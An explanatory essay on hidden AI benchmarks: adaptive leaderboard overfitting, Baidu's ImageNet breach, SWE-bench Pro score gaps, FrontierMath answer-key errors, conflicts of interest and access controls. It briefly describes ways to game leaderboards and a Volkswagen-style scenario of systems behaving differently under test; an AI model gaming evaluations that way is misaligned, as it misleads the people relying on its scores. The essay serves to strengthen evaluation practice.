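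Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far it can go. They study competitions like those on Kaggle, a platform where entrants submit predictions and see their scores on a public ranking. In their example the ranking depends on 4,000 questions, each with the answer 0 or 1. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject proceeds as follows:

1. Fill in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every question.
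2. Submit all 1,000 and note the scores.
3. Throw away the sheets that scored below 50%, which leaves about 500.
4. Make a final sheet by taking, for each question, the answer that most of the remaining sheets give.

A coin-toss sheet gets 2,000 answers right on average, with a standard error of about 32. The sheets that survive step 3 are the lucky ones, and they average about 2,025. That is a tiny advantage, but all the surviving sheets have it, and it adds up. On a typical question, about 253 of the 500 sheets have the right answer and 247 the wrong one. The majority won't be right every time, because the split varies by chance from question to question. The normal approximation puts the final sheet's expected score at

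Φ(√(*k* / π*n*)),

where *k* is the number of coin-toss sheets, *n* is the number of questions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *k* = 1,000 and *n* = 4,000 this comes to 61%. Simply submitting the luckiest of the 1,000 sheets again would give only about 52.6%. With 10,000 sheets, the majority vote would reach 81%.

In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the entrant also had to answer 8,000 questions that did not count toward the ranking, and the final sheet still did no better than chance on those.

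### Error bounds for one test and for many

How far a hidden score can be from the truth depends on how people have used the test. The simplest case is a single system that nobody has tuned on the hidden tasks. If its true success rate is *p* and it attempts *n* tasks drawn at random, then a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, states that

Pr(|score − *p*| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²*n*).

Now suppose that a developer tests *k* systems and fixes all of them before seeing any score. The chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most *k* times as large:

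Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40*k*) / 2*n*).

The error bound depends on the number of systems only through a logarithm, so testing more of them raises the bound only slightly. With 4,000 tasks, the error is at most 2.1 points for one system, 3.6 points for 1,000 systems and 4.7 points for a million.

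The coin-toss entrant exceeded this bound threefold. The bound holds for the first 1,000 sheets, because the entrant filled them in before seeing any scores, but not for the last sheet, whose answers depend on those scores and through them on the hidden answers. Statisticians call such a choice of answers adaptive.

| Use of a hidden set of 4,000 questions | Growth of the error | Size of the error |
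|---|---|---|
| One system, fixed before the test | 1/√*n* | At most 2.1 points |
| 1,000 systems, all fixed before the test | √(ln *k* / *n*) | At most 3.6 points |
| 1,000 coin-toss sheets, then one built from their scores | √(*k* / *n*) | About 11 points |

The first two errors are upper limits that hold with 95% confidence. The third is the expected result of one particular attack.

Adaptive choices are so much worse because they greatly increase the number of systems the developer might build. If each reply from the evaluator can take *r* different values, there are *r*^*k* possible histories after *k* replies, and each could lead the developer to build a different system. A guarantee then has to cover *r*^*k* systems instead of *k*. The logarithm of *r*^*k* is *k* ln *r*, so the error can grow with the square root of *k*.

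In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use the same counting to show that a hidden set stays reliable if its replies together amount to only a few bits of information, because few histories are then possible.

Even a clever way of replying has limits. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an efficient method that answers arbitrary adaptive questions needs a hidden set whose size grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. Equivalently, Blum and Hardt state that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method using a hidden set of *n* examples can stay accurate for many more than *n*² adaptive questions.

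These are worst cases, and ordinary developers do much less damage. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photographs, in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. The public ranking used 3,600 photographs and the final ranking used 8,400 others. The leading entries scored about the same on both, with differences small enough to be due to chance. Likewise, years of tuning on the original ImageNet test explained little of the drop in scores on the rebuilt one. Blum and Hardt suggest that most people use the hidden score only to check whether their latest version is clearly better than their previous best, which reveals very little about the answers.

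The coin-toss attack is also hard to use on a language model benchmark. Random answers to research-level mathematics problems are almost never right, and each full run costs money. A more realistic worry is that a developer will test several versions and publish only the best result, because this requires no trick and many hidden sets are small.

### Reporting less

Evaluators can slow the leak of information about a hidden test set by limiting submissions or rounding scores. Kaggle did both, but it rounded to five decimal places, which hides almost nothing when one question out of 4,000 changes the score by 0.00025.

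Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it is a clear improvement. The evaluator sets a margin, say one point. If a new submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than the margin, the entrant sees the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise the entrant sees the previous best again. An entrant whose true scores are 70.2, 70.6, 69.9 and 71.8 sees 70, 70, 70 and 72.

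The Ladder defeats the coin-toss attack because the entrant can no longer tell which sheets did better than average. For nearly all of the 1,000 submissions, the entrant just sees the old best score again. Only a handful set a new record, and a majority vote over so few sheets gains little. In the simulated attack, the score under the Ladder stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

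Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin the Ladder's error grows no faster than

(ln(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3),

even if the entrant chooses every submission adaptively. The number of submissions is back inside a logarithm. The guarantee itself is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, their theorem only ensures that the error stays below about 22 points, although for a million submissions the figure rises only to about 26. In exchange, the Ladder gives up on scoring every submission and promises only that the best score so far is roughly right. When Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its own margin to the photograph competition, the top ten hardly changed.

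Thresholdout, the reusable holdout algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, suits a researcher who has training data from the same source as the hidden set. The researcher tries each idea on the training data, and the algorithm compares the result with the one on the hidden set. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they agree. If they aren't, the algorithm returns the hidden-set result with random noise added. The number of ideas a researcher can check this way grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of mismatches stays below roughly the square of that size. A benchmark with public and hidden tasks could use the public ones as the training data. But the method assumes that both sets are random draws from the same pool, and benchmark makers often take them from different places.

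### Baidu and the ImageNet server

All such limits depend on knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one entrant holds several accounts under the Ladder, the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

In June 2015, the organisers of the ImageNet competition announced that a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had exceeded the submission limit on the competition's test server. Entrants could download the test images but not the labels, and could submit predictions for scoring twice a week. Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in less than six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48. They made more than 40 of those submissions in five days in March. The organisers asked the team not to submit again for twelve months, and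 Baidu apologised.

Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, 0.24 points below Google's 4.82%. With 100,000 test images, the standard error of such a result is only about 0.07 points. But if their mistakes were independent, the best of 200 equally good systems would, on average, beat its true error rate by about 0.18 points, three quarters of Baidu's lead. The actual gain from selection was probably smaller, because versions of one system mostly make the same mistakes. But a team that builds each version on the results of earlier ones can gain more than it would from simple selection. The limit mattered because we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the lead was real.

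### The gap between public and hidden scores

When a benchmark has both public and hidden tasks, an evaluator can run the same system on both and subtract one score from the other. Like the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test, the gap combines inflation of the public score, a difference in difficulty, and chance, so it isn't a direct measure of inflation. To address the difference in difficulty, the team that built GSM1k checked that its new problems were no harder than the public ones.

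SWE-bench Pro shows the problem with lacking such a check. Scale Labs' results page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. The page describes the commercial tasks as harder, but also treats the drop as a sign that unseen code measures generalisation more realistically. If the commercial tasks are harder, scores would fall even if no model had seen the public ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to "the difficulty of navigating enterprise codebases".

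Differences in task difficulty could easily explain a gap this large. Scale Labs notes that on some projects no model solved more than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half. The commercial subset comes from only 18 codebases, so a different choice of startups might have moved the scores by several points in either direction. The published margins of error don't cover this variation, because they treat the tasks as independent.

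The test budget can distort the gap even more. Deng and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public subset and 9.1% on the commercial one. That difference may not all be contamination, because Scale reran the public test with up to 250 steps per task and no cost limit, while the commercial scores appear to come from earlier runs that stopped after 50 steps. GPT-5's public score rose from 23.1% in the early runs to 41.8% in the later ones, so the gap between its public score and its commercial score of 14.9% is either 8 or 27 points, depending on which public run is used. The larger figure also mixes reasoning settings, since Deng and colleagues list the 41.8% under high effort and the 14.9% under medium.

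Newer results allow a fairer comparison because Scale used mini-swe-agent on both subsets for four models. Morph republishes both of Scale's rankings as they stood in September 2026. The margins in the table combine the published 95% intervals of the two scores.

| Model | Public subset | Commercial subset | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |
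| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |

If the commercial tasks differed only in being harder, we would expect all four models to lose a similar amount. GPT-5.4 lost 10.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 and fell from second place among the four to last. This could mean that more of the public tasks' solutions were in GPT-5.4's training data, or that Opus 4.6 is better at the kind of code startups write. The difference may also be partly chance, because it is only just larger than its margin of error of about 10 points and is the largest among the six possible pairs of models.

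The held-out subset would make a better comparison, because Deng and colleagues designed it to mirror the public one, but Scale says that it will not put the results on its public rankings. Even if it did, a small gap between public and held-out scores would not prove that the public ones are free of inflation, because a gap shows only inflation that affects the public tasks more than the hidden ones. The fixes for both subsets are on the web, so a model might have memorised both, and practice on similar tasks would also raise both scores.

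The public subset of SWE-bench Pro has lost much of its value. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, after the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the 731 tasks faulty, and software engineers found 249.

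If the lower count of faulty tasks is right, a system that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of them. Some have tests that are too lenient, so an incomplete fix can pass. Others, like the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, favour a system that has memorised the original fix. Morph reports that Scale released a checked set of 642 public tasks in September. It also notes that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had no score on either subset in November, so there is no gap to interpret for some of the strongest models.

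### Do hidden tests stay useful for longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looked at 60 text benchmarks and did not find that hidden tests take longer to saturate. One might expect them to, since developers can't train directly on hidden tasks.

They measure saturation by comparing the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best model's, *s*₅. First they estimate the standard error of the difference:

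SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*^α), with α = 0.5.

Then they divide the difference by this error and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and *S* = exp(−*R*²).

An index near 1 means the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The estimated error is 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and *S* is 0.92, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation. Humanity's Last Exam, where the top five spanned 11.4 points, has an index of 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

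The exponent α makes a large difference. The usual formula for the standard error divides by *n*, the number of tasks, which corresponds to α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n*, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. MATH-500 then counts as if it had about 22 problems instead of 500. With α = 1 its index would be 0.14, which falls in their "low" category. They found that such choices change the order of the benchmarks little, but only 18.3% keep the same category when α changes from 0.5 to 1. The figure of 29 saturated benchmarks is therefore much less reliable than the ranking.

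The index also measures only whether the top models are indistinguishable, while Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires them to be close to the highest score the test allows as well. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, gets an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only around 79%. The researchers describe this as stagnation, which better models may end.

They found that public and private benchmarks had similar indices. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list private test sets among the safeguards that do not prevent saturation, and explain that the sets offer no protection once developers know what kind of tasks are in them. That explanation is plausible, because practice on similar tasks can raise scores, but the study didn't test it.

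The evidence for the finding is thin, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy, a simple count would not have reached the usual 5% threshold for significance. With 29 of the 60 benchmarks saturated, four picked at random have a 6.5% chance of all being unsaturated. Akhtar and colleagues got more from the data by using the full index and a regression that accounts for age and other properties, but four cases can't rule out a large effect.

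Two other properties, age and size, predicted saturation more consistently in the regression. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger *n* shrinks the error in the formula, which lowers the index for the same gap between models.

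Saturation is different from inflation because a test also saturates when the best systems have all learned to do the tasks, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, where almost all the problems are private, means the test can do little to distinguish future systems, but the score is much better evidence of mathematical ability than the same score on public problems would be. A hidden test that saturates because systems improved has worked as intended. To find out whether secrecy prevents inflation, researchers would have to compare scores on public and hidden tasks from the same pool. A study of how closely the top models cluster can't replace that comparison.

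## Errors and doubts that secrecy creates

Hiding a test's tasks helps ensure they are new to the system. It also stops outsiders from checking whether the answer keys are correct and whether the tasks represent the ability named in the claim. If a public test marks a right answer wrong, anyone who examines the failed task can find the mistake. With a hidden test, the developer sees only a lower score and has to rely on the test's owner to look for the cause.

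### The FrontierMath correction

More than 60 mathematicians helped Epoch AI build FrontierMath. Problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are research-level. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch completed the 300 problems in the lower tiers in February 2025 and the 50 in Tier 4 that June. The consultancy Digital Applied reports in its article *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that early human reviews suggested about one problem in 20 needed correcting.

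Running strong models on a test has exposed some errors in it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a run of GPT-5.2 Pro during which staff found faults in two problems. Two model versions should have received credit for both problems, and three others for one of them. Epoch fixed the problems and raised the scores.

In a notice dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June, with these changes:

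| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final share was about eight times the early estimate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A small error is enough to invalidate a problem because the test gives credit only for the final answer.

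Epoch AI's changelog gives the counts but doesn't describe the errors, so outsiders can't check that the 135 corrected problems are now right. An AI-assisted review may also miss errors when the model makes the same mistake as the problem's author, because it is most likely to flag a problem when the model's answer differs from the key.

GPT-6 Astra later got a near-perfect score on Tier 4. The answers are hard to guess, so few of the answer keys can still be wrong, unless the model makes the same mistakes as the problem writers or had learned the keys, some of which OpenAI holds.

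### What the old scores still support

Scores rose across the board in version 2, while the rankings stayed similar. Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern. Suppose that a share *e* of the tasks have keys that no correct solution can match, and that these tasks are otherwise as hard as the rest. A system that can solve a share *p* of the tasks will then score about

*p*(1 − *e*).

With *e* = 0.38, as on Tier 4, a system that can solve 80% of the problems scores about 50%, and one that can solve 60% scores about 37%. The better system's lead shrinks from 20 points to 12. On the 48 private problems of the old Tier 4, a lead of 20 points is about 2.2 standard errors, and a lead of 12 is only about 1.2. Errors can therefore make it much harder to detect which system is better, even when they don't change the order.

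The ranking of systems can change if the errors aren't spread evenly. A wrong answer key on a very hard problem lowers the scores of only the systems that can solve it. GPT-5.2 Pro lost two points because of the two faulty problems that Epoch found earlier, while the older GPT-5 Pro lost only one.

Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, scored 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the correction. I doubt the correction explains all of it. The percentages fit 17 problems solved out of 48 and 29 out of 40, a gain of 12. Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4, so the correction alone could account for that gain only if the model had failed all of them before and solved all of them afterwards. Chance or different test settings probably contributed.

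The old scores are reasonable evidence of which of two models was better, if both were tested on the same version and the gap was large. They also give a rough lower bound on how many problems a model solved, because a wrong answer would rarely match the key. They don't support a claim such as "GPT-5.5 solves 35% of research-level problems". A chart that combines old and new scores would show a leap in June 2026 that came partly from the change in the test.

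### Does openness find errors sooner?

Open tests also contain many errors, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro showed, and the errors can go uncorrected for years. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, dates from 2020. In December 2026, Yue and Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder reported 63 wrong answer keys in it, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They compared twelve models' answers to 5,406 questions. In 61 cases, the models' shared answer was correct.

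By comparison, FrontierMath's errors lasted about 15 months in the lower tiers and less than a year in Tier 4. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro within a year of its release and SWE-bench Verified more than a year after its release. These few cases don't suggest that openness alone speeds up correction, but they don't rule it out either, because all of these reviews date from 2026, when models had become good enough to help with the checking.

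Openness has a clearer advantage in letting more people check a test for errors. Yue and Vance didn't need permission from MMLU's makers, and OpenAI could audit a test that belonged to Scale AI. Other researchers can dispute their findings question by question. Almost nobody outside Epoch could have audited FrontierMath in this way.

### Whether the tasks match the claim

A test can have a perfect answer key and still measure a different ability from the one claimed. FrontierMath requires answers that a computer can check, such as a whole number or a matrix. The blog post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that contests with such answers usually require different skills from contests that require proofs. A model may find the right number without being able to show why it is right.

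Some problem authors have described cases like this. Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems, wrote two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved. He judged the solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. In another case, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 appears to have found a 2011 preprint that saved it much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

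One author thinks models fail his problem because they take the shortcut of making a plausible assumption and never try to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he tried to prove the assumption and found that the truth was more complicated.

Outsiders know about these cases because Epoch published the authors' comments. For most of the other solved problems, they can't tell whether the model did the mathematics that the author had in mind. The scores are therefore better evidence that models can find correct answers to research-level problems than that they can do mathematical research. A reader commented under the same post that the problems require such different skills that it is hard to know what a score of 30% or 60% means.

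*Measuring what Matters* (2025), the review by Bean and colleagues, makes eight recommendations to benchmark makers. An outsider can use a published document to check whether they followed some of these, such as defining the ability, comparing models with proper statistics and justifying the link between score and ability. It is much harder to check this way whether the tasks are a representative sample, or what kinds of mistakes the models make.

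### Hiding the content and publishing the design

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which a test's content is kept private and refreshed regularly, while its whole design is published. The content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching answers to keys and the formula that combines the results into a score. The design is a definition of the ability the test should measure, together with the evidence that its scores do measure it.

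They compare five tests with this ideal. The SAT is an American college admissions exam, and NIST runs the Face Recognition Vendor Test for makers of face recognition software. SEAL is Scale AI's set of rankings based on unpublished questions. On Chatbot Arena, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. HELM, from Stanford, tests language models in 42 scenarios, and its measures include accuracy, fairness and robustness.

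| Test | Hidden | Published | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Questions in current use | Test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Its security relies partly on people's limited memory |
| NIST's face recognition test | Test images, often even after the evaluation | Protocols, error rates and analyses of demographic bias | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
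| SEAL | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad categories and general method | Scale also sells training data |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' requests, until they type them | Ranking formula and voting data | Developers can test many versions and publish the best |
| HELM | Almost nothing, except some medical items | Questions, model outputs and scoring code | Models can train on the questions |

The SAT comes close to matching the proposal, though none of the five matches it fully. The College Board, which owns the exam, has compared students' SAT scores with their grades through four years of college. Truong and colleagues describe no comparable follow-up for SEAL, Chatbot Arena or HELM. But the College Board was studying its own product, so readers have to trust it or rely on outside reviewers.

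NIST has an easier task than the makers of general AI tests because it can directly measure what its claims describe, which is how often software wrongly matches two people's faces or fails to match two images of the same person. A SEAL ranking in "coding" is less direct evidence of coding ability, and the public can't see the questions that would help them judge how strong that evidence is.

Truong and colleagues rate trust as high for both NIST and HELM, although NIST keeps its test data private and nearly everything in HELM is public. They rate trust in SEAL as only moderate. This suggests that trust depends at least as much on who runs a test as on how much of it is public. However, the ratings are their own judgements, and most of them work at Stanford, where HELM was developed.

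The proposal is unclear about whether scoring rules should be hidden. Truong and colleagues count the rules as content, which they want to hide, but they also list "scoring criteria" among what a transparent design should reveal. They argue that making Chatbot Arena's ranking formula public encourages developers to optimise for it. But in their main example, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before publishing the strongest, and for that it needed only to see each version's score, not the formula. Hiding the scoring rules would also make the results harder to interpret, because readers need to know, for instance, whether a half-finished answer earns any points.

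Publishing a test's design also does little to expose wrong answer keys. Epoch published FrontierMath's prompt, token limit and scoring rule but kept most of the problems private, which is close to what Truong and colleagues recommend. Readers could not have learned from this information that 42% of the problems needed correcting or removing.

Advocates of full openness would publish the questions too. They argue that any hidden part favours people with special access, and that test makers should counter contamination by continually adding new tasks. Supporters of full secrecy reply that models can memorise anything public, and that measuring ability accurately matters more than letting outsiders repeat the test.

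### Companies that sell training data and rank their clients

The owner of a hidden test may have reasons to favour some of the systems it tests. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) criticise companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models on private tests. Scale AI, for example, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. A company in this position could choose questions that suit a client, and outsiders would have no way to find out. Bansal and Maini don't accuse Scale of doing so, and they say they don't see the effect in its current rankings.

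Bias can also arise when everyone acts in good faith. A company may use similar questions for training and testing, or hire the same people to write training examples and judge the models' answers. These people may then prefer models that have learned to write as they do. Bansal and Maini simulated this second possibility with language models in place of people:

1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered the same 10,000 instructions.
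2. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's.
3. Both copies responded to 805 new requests.
4. GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better response to every request.

With GPT-4o as judge, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers nearly tied with the copy trained on Claude's answers, winning 50.7% of the comparisons. With Claude as judge, the same copy clearly lost, winning only 39.1%.

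Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and conclude that each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers. Their data don't establish this, because both percentages come from the same difference of 93 votes between the judges, divided by different totals. That difference could come almost entirely from Claude's bias, if the two copies were equally good, or entirely from GPT-4o's, if the copy trained on Claude's answers really was better by 61 to 39.

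The result also may not apply to human judges, or to tests where each question has one right answer. A judge's taste matters much less in those tests, although the choice of questions can still favour a client.

Bansal and Maini want evaluators to disclose their financial interests publicly, and they want the organisations that test models to be separate from those involved in training them. They point to finance, where regulations require firms to keep divisions with conflicting interests apart. Maini himself also works in the industry, at DatologyAI, which curates training data.

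Scale has publicly answered such doubts mostly by describing how SEAL works. According to Truong and colleagues, experts in each field design and review the questions, Scale publishes its general method, and it excludes models that may have seen the questions through an API. It also plans outside review. Excluding those models helps protect against leaks, and using experts helps prevent poor questions, but neither removes the incentive to please a client. Outside review could help if the reviewers see the questions and can publish what they find.

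Another company in the same business has tried to measure the bias of its judges. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) presents a language test from TrainAI, the training-data business of the translation company RWS. In one part, a model translates English sentences into another language and back, and language models from three providers judge how much of the meaning survives. The researchers measured how far the judges favoured their own providers' models, and checked the panel's scores against those of professional annotators.

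Vals AI's *About Vals* argues that AI needs independent evaluators because the companies that build models often produce or run the tests. Vals keeps its own test sets private and has released much of its testing software. But the page invites AI developers to work with Vals, and it does not include the kind of financial statement that Bansal and Maini request.

### Partial remedies

The owner of a hidden test can publish a few sample tasks. Epoch AI has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, with records of models' attempts to solve them. At the original error rate, a random sample of 12 would contain about five problems that need correction, so experts who worked through it would almost certainly find some. But owners usually choose their samples, and they may choose the clearest tasks. Even if 12 randomly chosen problems had no errors, the error rate in the whole set could still be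 as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The examples released with M-GATE show even less about the quality of the hidden questions, because they aren't part of the live test.

A human baseline helps readers judge how hard the hidden tasks are. Digital Applied reports that at a 2025 competition at MIT, teams drawn from about 40 exceptional undergraduates and experts attempted 23 problems from FrontierMath's lower tiers. The teams averaged 19%, and together they solved 35%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers in version 2, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The competition took place before the correction, so wrong answer keys may have lowered the human teams' scores too.

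Outside reviewers can inspect the tasks in confidence and publish their verdict. A panel that checked 50 randomly chosen problems from the original FrontierMath could have estimated the error rate to within about 13 percentage points, enough to show that the early estimate of 5% was far too low. The reviewers would have to solve the problems themselves, which takes a lot of expert time for research-level mathematics.

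It also matters what a panel is asked to judge. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* names three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, who review proposals for a separate collection of unsolved problems, but they judge only whether a problem is notable. In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as an initiative to audit AI benchmarks. Auditing a hidden test requires its owner's cooperation, and Epoch's own tests need an auditor from outside Epoch.

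Publishing the tasks after the test lets outsiders check the results much more fully. First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research mathematics problems between 2 and 5 October. Thirty experts then graded the solutions for correctness, exposition and credit given to earlier work, without knowing which system had written them. On 14 October the project published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the code, the costs and the system logs. Anyone can now look for grading mistakes or argue that the problems were a poor sample of research mathematics.

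This openness is expensive and keeps the test small, because First Proof needs new problems and expert graders for every round. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, which is compatible with a true success rate between 60% and 98%.

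## How access to hidden tasks is controlled

A model can answer a hidden question only if the question and the model's weights, the numbers set in training, are on the same machine. Whoever runs that machine can normally read both. An evaluator can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers without sharing the questions. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so testing one requires sending either the tasks to the developer or the model to the evaluator.

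Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this dilemma with sets. Let *P*_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*_M what the owner needs to know from the evaluator. *P*_E and *R*_E are the same for the evaluator. The two have a mutual privacy problem when

*P*_M ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M ≠ ∅,

that is, when each needs something that the other wants to hide. Evaluators need to run the weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars to produce and which a thief could copy in full. It is less obvious why a developer would need to see the tasks, since a model can take a mathematics test without its maker reading the questions. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers want to be sure evaluators stay within agreed limits, and the easiest way to be sure is to watch what they send.

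In practice, evaluators nearly always send the tasks to the developer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026) know of no case where a developer gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, because outside testing is mostly voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline.

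### Marker strings and locked files

The weakest controls, such as marker strings, protect only against accidental training on the test. A marker string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. A model that can complete the code from its first few characters has probably trained on one of the files. But the marker protects only copies that include it. Someone may paste a question into a forum post without the code, and a developer who wants to cheat can delete the code and keep the questions.

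Encrypting test files or protecting them with a password keeps out the web crawlers that collect training text, since crawlers don't enter passwords. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRUCE* that other copies of the test may still be on the web, and that a developer may have trained on it anyway. Anyone with the password could cheat, and the evaluator would notice only if the model recited questions or did much worse on a rebuilt test.

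### Promises not to keep the tasks

Restricting access to test files doesn't protect the tasks once an evaluator sends them to a developer's servers. Rajore and colleagues cite a review of published studies that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 42% of the papers, the researchers may have leaked test data to OpenAI, because they used the models under terms that allowed the company to improve its products with users' conversations. The review counted 4.7 million leaked test items from 263 benchmarks, meaning items that OpenAI received and was free to use. Nobody outside the company knows how many it trained on.

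Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider promises not to store the test's inputs and outputs. The provider's servers still have to read each question to answer it, and the evaluator can't see whether they also save a copy. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers apply zero retention to outside evaluations, and whether anyone could verify it if they did. A whistleblower would be more likely than the evaluator to expose a breach. The evaluator's best check is to rebuild the test with new questions, as Scale AI did with GSM8k.

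An evaluator who tests through an API also can't tell which model is answering, so the developer could supply a more capable or more cautious version than the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. Some of the company's cars had software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when evaluators are at work and controls the system throughout.

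Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers give every model version an arbitrary ID, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. If the developer is honest, this would make it easier to compare, for example, two evaluators' results, but a developer willing to swap models could also mislabel them.

### ARC Prize's rules

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* shows how much an evaluator can add to such contracts. The foundation sorts its tasks into three tiers:

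| Tier | Who can see the tasks | What the tasks are for |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and developers' servers during a test | Official scores of commercial models |
| Private | A small number of trusted parties | The private ranking in the ARC Prize competition |

ARC Prize requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider whose model it tests. It still calls the middle tier "semi-private" because it accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year so that the most important results come from fresh tasks. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the risk of leaks is why OpenAI's o3 was tested on the semi-private set and never on the fully private one.

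Models can't use web search during the test. ARC Prize says this is because a model's queries could leak semi-private tasks onto the web, though search could also let a model find answers. Code execution is off by default too.

ARC Prize refuses to serve as a development tool, so companies can't expect to submit repeated versions and learn from the scores. Some AI companies donate to ARC Prize, which lists its donors publicly and gives them no access to the hidden tasks. Staff and board members with a stake in a company take no part in decisions about it. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result.

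ARC Prize also requires a commercial API to bring in more than $10 million a month to qualify for official testing. It reasons that a company with so many customers is under pressure to build models that work generally, and so has less reason to tune them to one benchmark. This rule is harder to defend, because such a company may also have the most to gain from a high score on launch day.

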